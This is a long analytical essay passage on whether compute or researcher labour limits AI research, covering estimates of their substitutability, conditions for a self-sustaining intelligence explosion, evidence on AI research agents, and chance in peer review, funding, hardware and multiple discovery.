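| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 240 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 16 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above one, and complements if it is below one. Compute eventually becomes a bottleneck whenever σ is below one, but this can be a long way off. At σ = 0.9, a laboratory could still raise its effort 512-fold before reaching the limit. Predicting how AI will affect research over the next few years therefore requires a value for σ, because knowing only that it is below one doesn't help much.

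The ceiling also depends on the weights. Equal weights represent a laboratory that spends as much on researchers as on experiments. If salaries are a third of spending, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 drops from 2 to 1.5.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for frontier laboratories. They wanted to know whether better software alone, with the number of chips fixed, could cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate.

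Their method uses the fact that computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a laboratory with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2 between compute and researchers will use four times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5, it will use only 41 percent more, so it will spend less on compute per researcher than before.

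Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute.

They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as the largest models grow. The relevant quantity would then be the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to full scale, which is its research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run. With this number in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve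 nothing without extra experiments.

The same data can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages don't change, and a laboratory quadruples its compute per researcher. That looks like σ = 2. But if frontier training runs have also become four times as large, a near-frontier experiment now costs twice as much, and the laboratory runs the same number per researcher as before. That looks like σ = 0, because the laboratory has not replaced experiments with labour even though experiments became more expensive.

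Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate enormously.

The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the regression can estimate σ only from how staff numbers moved with prices, after allowing for training compute. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in the same year puts experiments and other development at about nine times the cost of final runs. The assumption would bias σ if the true ratio changed over the decade, but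 not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

Other figures are also rough. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Wages come from accounts for some years and from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using. When a company released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's training compute. The data cover only four companies, whose compute grew steadily throughout, so many other trends could have produced the same pattern.

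The contrast between the two versions remained in a check that excluded 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, and in another that used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But calculating compute prices differently reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

Whether talent and computing power can replace each other affects what a software-only explosion would require. If σ is above one, φ + λ must exceed one, where φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones and λ measures how discoveries respond to effort. Whitfill and Wu consider that possible. If σ is below one, φ alone must exceed one, which they find implausible because progress would then speed up even with a constant number of human researchers.

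Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to find out whether talent and computing power can replace each other. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. The experiment would cost less with AI labour than with human labour. The laboratory could spend even less by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

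### How judgement can save compute

Researchers who know how laboratories work disagree about this almost as much as the two estimates differ. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on separate chips, and compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

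Most of the five said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. But all five thought abundant labour would still speed up progress, because it could get more out of each experiment.

The most obvious way to save computing power is to avoid experiments that fail. Some fail because of coding errors, and others because a researcher was confused about the question and notices only after seeing the results. With more labour, someone could watch every experiment as it runs and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. AI researchers could also read the whole literature before choosing what to try. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones could help a great deal. Another thought that competent people already choose nearly as well as possible, and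 that noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments.

The table gives their estimates of how much faster overall progress would be, and how much less time experiments would take with each improvement.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than bugs | more than bugs |
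| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" |
| 5 | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

Some ranges for overall progress reflect different time spans. For example, Researcher 1 thought that three years of progress would take two years, and 30 years of progress would take ten.

The largest disagreement is about smaller experiments. Laboratories already test most ideas on small models first, and those tests mainly require time to write the code. Cheap labour would allow many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

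This is also the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. If researchers can predict the results of a frontier experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind would not change σ. But if better judgement keeps shrinking the experiments researchers need, labour can replace compute.

The interviewees' overall estimates, which Forethought summarises as 2 to 20 times the current pace, imply rough values of σ. If the two inputs have equal weights and discoveries are proportional to effort, a 900-fold increase in labour doubles the pace when σ is 0.5 and raises it 20-fold when σ is 0.93. Nearly all of these estimates are therefore consistent with talent and computing power being complements, but the practical difference between the two ends of the range is large.

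Five people are too few to represent the field, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. Their views probably lean towards fast progress. They answered in March 2024, before companies had capable coding agents, and some of their answers are inconsistent. Researcher 5 expected a threefold to tenfold increase overall, but their estimated gains from better experiments, including 5 percent from better use of resources, multiply to only about 1.5. Another interviewee warned that more engineers can slow a project down, because they have to review one another's code.

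### Chips that work as researchers

Until recently, a laboratory's chips and its researchers were separate purchases. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, lets the laboratory turn one into the other. Whitfill and Wu write research labour as:

L = H + A · K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute for running agents, and c is the compute initially needed to run one agent as good as a human researcher. A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling it doubles the number of agents that the same chips can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) leaves out the humans and multiplies compute by efficiency to get the size of the research workforce. Improvements to algorithms then enlarge the workforce that looks for further improvements.

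Agents still need experiments, and the two compete for chips, which a laboratory can move from one use to the other. Suppose a laboratory starts with half its chips running agents and half running experiments, and agents become 100 times as efficient. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory does best by giving experiments 91 percent of the chips. Research effort then rises 3.3-fold, and no further gain in agents' efficiency could raise it above four times its starting level. If σ is 2, the laboratory does best by giving agents almost all the chips, and effort rises about 50-fold.

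This calculation assumes that agents can do everything human researchers do. If they can't, the work that only humans can do becomes another bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a large number of tasks, all of which must be done by people or machines. It uses a typical σ between tasks of 0.5, taken from earlier estimates covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so they may not apply to machines.

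Machines and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of spending on research and development. If they became infinitely good at the tasks they already perform, and researchers shifted their budgets accordingly, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast (1/(2/3)²). Jones points out that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which he could not do by hand in a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

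Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of what human researchers do now, progress could be up to 4 times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it could be up to 225 times as fast. Jones expects much less acceleration in fields that depend on physical experiments, such as particle physics, than in pure mathematics or software design. AI research is in between, because its experiments are software but need scarce chips.

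### When progress would sustain itself

Agents make the link between research and capability circular, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more human researchers or compute. Their condition for such a self-sustaining acceleration is:

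return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They put the return to research (growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort) at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1 percent increase in training compute added about 0.065 points across past models. They assume that 1 percent more efficient algorithms would add the same amount.

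The remaining term is how much research effort increases when a model gains one point. The condition requires an increase of at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that minimum, the loop just sustains itself. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points, which increases research effort by 1 percent. This eventually makes algorithms another 1 percent more efficient.

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. In a company survey, Anthropic's staff said that a version of Claude slightly earlier than Opus 4.8 made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not helped them at all, productivity rose by ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent, per point. To meet the 15 percent threshold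 over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not happening yet. They think the fourfold figure is too high, and that speeding up human tasks raises research effort by less than the speedup, because labour is only one input. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 percent per point.

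The threshold is uncertain because estimates of the return vary. Ho's guess about efficiency growth implies a return of about 2.1, which lowers the threshold to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9, which would put the threshold between 8 and 13 percent. According to the paper, AI has not yet raised productivity enough, but newer systems are probably getting close.

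The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and each extra point probably helps researchers more than the one before. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the increase would have been 17 percent for each of those points.

Meeting the condition at one moment would not guarantee continued acceleration. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute that process needs to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the parts AI can improve have little room left for improvement.

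In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of AI improvement that a single measure of capability combines. One lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and the other gets more work from the same chips on tasks AI can already do. He argues that if all labour were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

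In his model, AI must both get cheaper and take on new tasks to sustain an acceleration. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks humans still do limit the pace of research. With his elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, automating half of them allows at most 5.9 times as much research, however cheap the agents are. If AI only takes on new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

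Tadepalli expresses each kind as a return, which has to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the limit. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency alone accounts for 45 percent of the variation in the result.

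Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs agents but leaves out the compute for experiments, so his figures give no evidence about the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If experiments have to grow with frontier models, progress could still slow down when both of his conditions hold.

### Low apples and high apples

All of these models assume that, on tasks agents can do, more agents can take the place of more people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, doubt that they can. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. Humans can reach every apple, but an agent is like a short, fast robot that can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is:

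h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to an algorithm, and an agent could only ever find 40 of them. Each run finds 90 percent of those the agent could still find, while each year a human team finds 36 percent of all the improvements it has not yet found. The agent's first run and the team's first year both find 36, but the second run adds much less than the team's second year. After two runs the agent has found about 40 improvements, and after two years the team has found 59.

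The model therefore implies that each new generation of agents produces a quick gain, then stalls until a better one arrives. A laboratory should use agents first, because they are cheap, and return to human effort once the agents have made the discoveries that are easy enough for them. Those discoveries are a lasting gain, but humans make the remaining ones at the same proportional rate as before. Acceleration can still sustain itself if the agents' discoveries make the next generation more capable and there are enough discoveries just beyond the current generation's ability.

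The examples in Cunningham and Shetty's article fit this description fairly well. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found around 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but did not consider any of them groundbreaking.

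A public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible provides evidence over a longer period. Contestants broke the record 77 times, reducing the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, and AI helped set four recent records. Two of the AI contributions each cut the time by about 1 percent. Muon, a new method that humans devised for adjusting a model's internal numbers, had earlier cut it by 21 percent.

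Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in early 2026 could improve an already well-optimised algorithm by as much as a week to a month of professional work would. They expect agents to do best where tests are quick and cheap, such as finding better instructions for a finished model. The early, most expensive stage of training should be harder, because it takes so long to find out whether a change works at scale. Their model doesn't account for scarce compute, so it may overstate how useful agents are at that stage.

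### What agents have achieved so far

The most impressive figures come from the AI labs themselves. Besides the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Google reports that its agent AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster and freed 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity by scheduling jobs better.

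These companies have data that nobody else has, but they also benefit from appearing to be ahead. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. Google's results are easier to interpret because they measure the saving directly, but both come from problems where a computer can score each attempt.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most benchmarks for AI agents test software engineering, which belongs mainly to the second stage, so high scores may be weak evidence that an agent can choose good ideas. There is some evidence that AI can also help with that choice. The paper cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately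 than human experts.

Outsiders who test agents generally find that they are better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated them on long research projects at a cost of around $100,000. Within a well-defined problem, the agents could propose practical directions, write working code and improve on their results. The paper concluded that they behave "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

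Tests of AI research agents define success differently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists earlier agents and how they were judged. Some worked on problems that a computer could score, such as training a small language model faster, where agents reportedly beat a human baseline. Others wrote whole papers for human reviewers to assess. A good score on the first kind of problem is weak evidence that an agent can choose a worthwhile research question.

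*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared agents' choices with those human researchers made in 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR, a leading AI conference. In 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reach the papers' key decisions, even with comparable background information. An agent that chose differently might still have found something equally good, so the test measures similarity to successful researchers rather than the quality of the agents' ideas. But if agents lack research taste, running more copies will use up scarce experiments without finding many of the ideas that matter most.

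## Chance in discovery and recognition

Even researchers with excellent taste need luck. Their experiments may not turn up anything useful, reviewers and funders may not recognise a good result, and the tools of the time may not suit the idea.

Luck in results is the easiest kind to calculate. When Karpathy's agent tried changes to a small model's training, about one in 35 worked. If each change has that chance of success, a team that can afford ten tries has a 75 percent chance of finding nothing, while a team that can afford 100 has about a 6 percent chance. A larger budget therefore makes results more predictable. In physics, a scientist's most cited paper is as likely to be their first as their last, so experience doesn't have the same effect there.

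### Two committees for the same papers

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where a committee of other researchers decides which papers to accept. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence were in charge of this process at NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

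| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent. Before seeing the results, Cortes had guessed 25 percent and Lawrence 20 percent. Two committees accepting papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have disagreed on about 36 percent. Most of the agreement was about what to reject. At least one committee accepted 65 of the papers, and for two-thirds of those the outcome depended on which committee read them.

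NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35 percent. Each committee would again have rejected about half of what the other accepted. The difference from the first experiment's 26 percent is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that growth had made reviewing more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviewing at the ICLR conference from its ordinary review records, and one version of its simulation reproduces the 23 percent almost exactly.

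The NeurIPS organisers asked committee members about the papers on which two committees had disagreed in 2021. The organisers reported that some of these papers were borderline, and that in other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Only 7 percent of the replies said that the other committee had been right, while 45 percent stood by the original decision.

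Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement in 2014 to personal opinion. They treated each reviewer's score as a sum:

score = quality + leniency + opinion

Quality is the part of a review score that all of a paper's reviewers share, leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score every paper high or low, and opinion is what that reviewer alone thinks of the paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so opinion accounted for half of the variation in scores after correcting for leniency.

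This model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers' scores. Cortes and Lawrence consider that consistent with the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. But averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel out much of their personal opinion and raise the correlation to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The committees agreed less than the model implies, by about three standard errors. Perhaps reviewers on a committee influence one another when they discuss a paper, so some of their apparent agreement about its quality is only that committee's view.

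### Whether reviewers pick the right papers

Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The difference may be partly statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

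More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. In *APRES* (2026), language-model committees disagreed with one another less often than the human committees at NeurIPS. But as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would also agree, and both would be wrong. If every conference relied on the same model, a paper that the model underrated would be rejected everywhere. Human reviewers disagree, so a paper rejected by one conference may be accepted by another. A paper that half of all committees would accept has an 88 percent chance of getting into at least one of three conferences, so bad luck with reviewers usually delays publication by months rather than preventing it.

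That is true only for authors who try again. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, traced 24,900 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025, and reports that 71 percent never appeared anywhere else. This figure is probably too high, because Huang also found records for 27,843 of all 36,113 submissions in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. ICLR accepted only 11,213 papers, so at least 16,630 rejected papers, or two-thirds, must have records there. Some of those records may be only of the original submission.

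Huang also found no relation between review scores and how far a paper later changed the direction of research. Huang measured that change by comparing the earlier work a paper built on with the later work that built on the paper. But the measure is unstable. When Huang processed the same citation data in a different order and with fewer samples, the new ranking of papers had almost no relation to the old one. Review scores could hardly predict a ranking that changes this much when it is recalculated, so the result is weak evidence that reviewers miss important papers.

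### After a narrow win or loss

A lucky decision can have lasting effects if it leads to others. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch grant programme for early-career researchers. Applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as applicants just below it with almost the same review scores. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners did better later because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for other grants less often.

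Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) seem to find the opposite in *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*. They compared young American scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health. A near miss made a scientist more than 10 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the agency's grant system. But the near-miss scientists who stayed wrote more highly cited papers in the long run than the narrow winners.

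The two results are compatible because one is about money and the other is about the papers of people who stayed. If the weakest scientists are the most likely to leave after a setback, the average quality of the rest rises even if nobody improves. If ability is normally distributed and the weakest tenth leave, the average rises by 0.2 standard deviations. On the scale of the Q factor among physicists, that would be about 9 percent more citations per paper. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by also removing the weakest winners, and those who had narrowly missed out still did better. They suggest that the setback itself may have improved the work of people who persevered.

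Neither study shows that luck in funding makes much difference to what a field discovers. The field may lose little if luck only decides which of two equally good people gets the money, but it loses more if talented people leave research and nobody equally good replaces them.

### The hardware lottery

Good results and favourable reviewers are not enough for an idea to succeed if it needs tools that don't exist yet. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives.

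Her main example is neural networks. Training one is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and a computer can do many of these multiplications at once because they don't depend on one another. The central processors of the 1980s and 1990s did only a few operations at a time. Researchers already had the main training method by then, and LeCun's team had used it to read handwritten digits, but larger networks took too long to train.

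Graphics chips changed this, although engineers had developed them for video games. Drawing a picture requires the same simple calculation for very many points, so the chips did many calculations at once. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming chips and won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Hooker also describes a Google project from the same year that needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

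Researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1980s were lucky that the video game market later produced graphics chips suited to their methods, since they had no influence over that market. Later researchers knew which chips they would be using. The designers of the transformer chose a structure that processes all the words of a training text at once, whereas the older LSTM had to go through them in order. This choice showed skill because they foresaw that it would make good use of graphics chips.

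A method that runs well on existing chips is more useful today, whatever the reason it suits them, but it might not be the best method on different hardware. This is hard to test because companies now design chips for the multiplications that neural networks need. An idea that requires another kind of calculation has to compete with methods whose hardware has had years of investment. Some ideas can therefore build up a cumulative advantage over others even when every researcher chooses sensibly.

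Similar cases occur in mathematics, where hardware plays no part. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) describes a theorem about groups of symmetries that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. Most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870. One explanation is that mathematicians overlooked Jordan's version because it was of little use until they classified the basic building blocks of such groups, more than a century later.

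### Whether someone else would have found it

Jordan's theorem got a second chance because other people rediscovered it. If most discoveries are made more than once, bad luck only delays them. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most are. He called a discovery that two or more people make independently a "multiple", and held that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception". In his view, once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will make the discovery.

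Whitty gives many examples from mathematics. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both discovered what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their books came out in 1712 and 1713, after their deaths. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved a central theorem about which problems are hard for computers, and Leonid Levin in Moscow discovered something roughly equivalent at about the same time. But a list of coincidences can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Merton's claim is also hard to refute, since he counted a discovery made by one person as a potential multiple. Others who might have made it could have stopped looking once they read about it.

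Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's claim on a much larger scale in *Is Science Inevitable?* They used the disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is (80 − 10)/150, or 0.47. If instead 10 cite only the new paper and 80 cite both, D is −0.47, which means that the new paper has drawn attention to the old work instead of replacing it.

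Li and colleagues selected 12,564 journal papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They counted papers as multiples if the papers had replaced the same earlier work, meaning the most cited paper in their reference lists. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reformulated results that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. Li and colleagues found that breakthroughs tend to come in such groups, and concluded that science would have advanced even if other people's versions had prevailed.

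Li and colleagues' evidence that discoveries are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. In 62 percent of cases, a highly disruptive paper belongs to the same field as the work it replaces, compared with 1.5 percent by chance, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology. The study also presents Rosalind Franklin's work on the structure of DNA as an alternative to Watson and Crick's, although the two were not independent, since Watson and Crick had relied on her data. It leaves out conference papers, which include much of the research on AI.

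The index can also miss the clearest cases, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the discovery of the same particle, now called the J/ψ meson. They published in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. The index therefore counted any later work that cited both papers as citing a paper together with one of its references. For one of the papers, this lowered D from 0.80 to −0.64, far below the cutoff Li and colleagues used.

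### Simultaneous discovery in AI

Kim and colleagues use another method to look for simultaneous discoveries, giving each paper a position that depends on the later research that builds on it. Two papers that make the same discovery should therefore end up close together. In a database of physics journals, they paired papers from the same year whose positions were closest, and checked the 80 papers from these pairs that had more than 300 citations. They judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries, 34 by independent teams and 30 by authors who had spread one discovery over several papers.

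Huang applied a similar method to ICLR papers and concluded that simultaneous discoveries are at least ten times rarer in AI than in physics. Huang started with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with very similar positions. Huang then removed pairs with shared authors, too few citations or no clear topic, which left 162 pairs, four of them on the same topic. One of the four was among the 80 closest pairs and passed a further check, which required that neither paper cited the other and that at least a fifth of the papers citing the less cited one also cited the more cited one.

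Huang's main explanation is that AI researchers post preprints (papers made public before peer review) months before a conference, so a second group reads and cites the first group's result. In a slower field, both groups would have published independently. Huang also suggests that topics change so quickly that one paper may already count as the original before the second reaches a conference, and that many papers look alike only because they aim at the same benchmark.

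The two studies don't support a comparison between the fields, because they counted different things. Kim and colleagues recognised independent discoveries by the authors' references to each other, whereas Huang's check rejects pairs in which one paper cites the other. The J/ψ papers would have failed that check, but this rule alone removed only seven of Huang's 80 closest pairs. A larger problem is that Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers. These are so sparse that requiring three per paper cut the number of pairs from 482,850 to 334. If one group published at ICLR and the other at NeurIPS, the search would have missed the pair.

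The share of pairs that pass depends almost entirely on which pairs the researcher examines. Only 0.2 percent of Huang's original pairs passed the citation check, compared with 61 of the 80 closest pairs, although all but one of those 80 were on different topics. The physics study examined only very highly cited papers that already had a close match. Neither study shows how common simultaneous discovery is in its field as a whole.

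### How long a discovery would have to wait

A simple model shows how much the number of competing groups matters. Suppose n groups are looking for the same idea and each has a constant chance of finding it, at a rate of r a year. Together they find it at a rate of nr, so the expected wait is 1/(nr) years. If one group drops out, the expected wait rises to 1/((n−1)r). The delay is the difference:

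delay = 1/((n−1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n−1)r)

If r = 0.2, a group working alone would take five years on average to make the discovery. Losing one of five such groups would delay it by an average of 1/(5 × 4 × 0.2) = 0.25 years, while losing one of two would delay it by 2.5 years.

This is the expected delay from losing a group before anyone knows who will succeed. The delay is longer if the lost group is the one that would have made the discovery, because the field has to wait for the next group, which takes 1/((n−1)r) years on average. With five groups, that is 15 months. Losing a group chosen beforehand causes an average delay of only three months, because four times out of five another group would have come first.

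| Groups | Expected wait | Delay if one group drops out beforehand | Delay if the actual discoverer had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 20 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 3 weeks | 7 months |

In the model, fast preprints could also make simultaneous discoveries rare without making any single group more important. If news of a discovery takes a year to reach the other four groups, there is a 55 percent chance that one of them will make the same discovery in the meantime. If the news takes a month, the chance is 6 percent. If the first group had failed, one of the others would have made the discovery an average of 15 months later in both cases. So even if Huang is right that simultaneous discoveries are rarer in AI, other groups may be just as able to make a discovery when one fails.

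### When groups are not independent

The calculation assumes that each group's chance of success is constant and doesn't depend on what the others do. Merton's followers made a similar assumption when they described multiples with a Poisson distribution, which models how many times an event happens when each occurrence is independent. Under that distribution, if ideas had one discoverer on average, about one in 170 of the ideas that anybody found would have five or more. Li and colleagues found far too many ideas with many discoverers to fit this pattern. Three other collections, including Merton's 264 cases, also had long tails. Li and colleagues conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent.

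A long tail can also arise among independent groups if some ideas are much easier to find than others, because easy ideas would have many discoverers and difficult ones few or none. The delay formula still holds for each idea, but using an average rate underestimates the average delay. Suppose half of all ideas have a rate of 0.35 and the other half 0.05, which averages 0.2. Losing one of five groups delays the easy ideas by less than two months and the difficult ones by a year. The average delay is seven months, more than twice the three months calculated from the average rate.

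The chance of making a discovery also changes over time. Whitty notes that some discoveries become possible for everyone at once when somebody supplies an "unlocking idea". Bernhard Riemann outlined a way to prove the prime number theorem in 1859, and two mathematicians completed separate proofs in 1896. If two people had each had a constant chance of success, low enough that the expected wait for the first proof was 37 years, the second would have followed within a year only about one time in 75. Such coincidences get more attention than ordinary cases, but other advances had more likely brought the proof within reach of both men. Losing either man would then have delayed the proof very little, whereas losing an advance that both relied on could have delayed it much longer.

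Groups can also fail together. If four of five laboratories have read the same papers and dismissed an idea for the same reason, only the fifth is looking for it. If the fifth drops out, the formula for five groups gives a delay of three months, but the true delay lasts until one of the others changes its mind. Unsuitable hardware has the same effect, because it lowers every group's chance of success at once. The number of groups in a field can therefore be a poor guide to how easily the field could replace one of them.

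The difficulty or expense of a search can also reduce the number of groups that attempt it. Whitty suggests that simultaneous discoveries become less likely when a proof depends on "big machinery", a large body of difficult theory that few people have mastered. For example, a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks was proved only in 1998, using such theory, and Whitty thinks it was very unlikely that somebody else would prove it at the same time. Very large training runs may limit AI research in a similar way. Thousands of researchers can test an idea that works on a few chips, but perhaps only two or three laboratories can afford to test one that shows its value only at the largest scale. If just two of them try it, each with a success rate of 0.2 a year, and the one that would have succeeded first fails, the discovery is delayed by five years on average.

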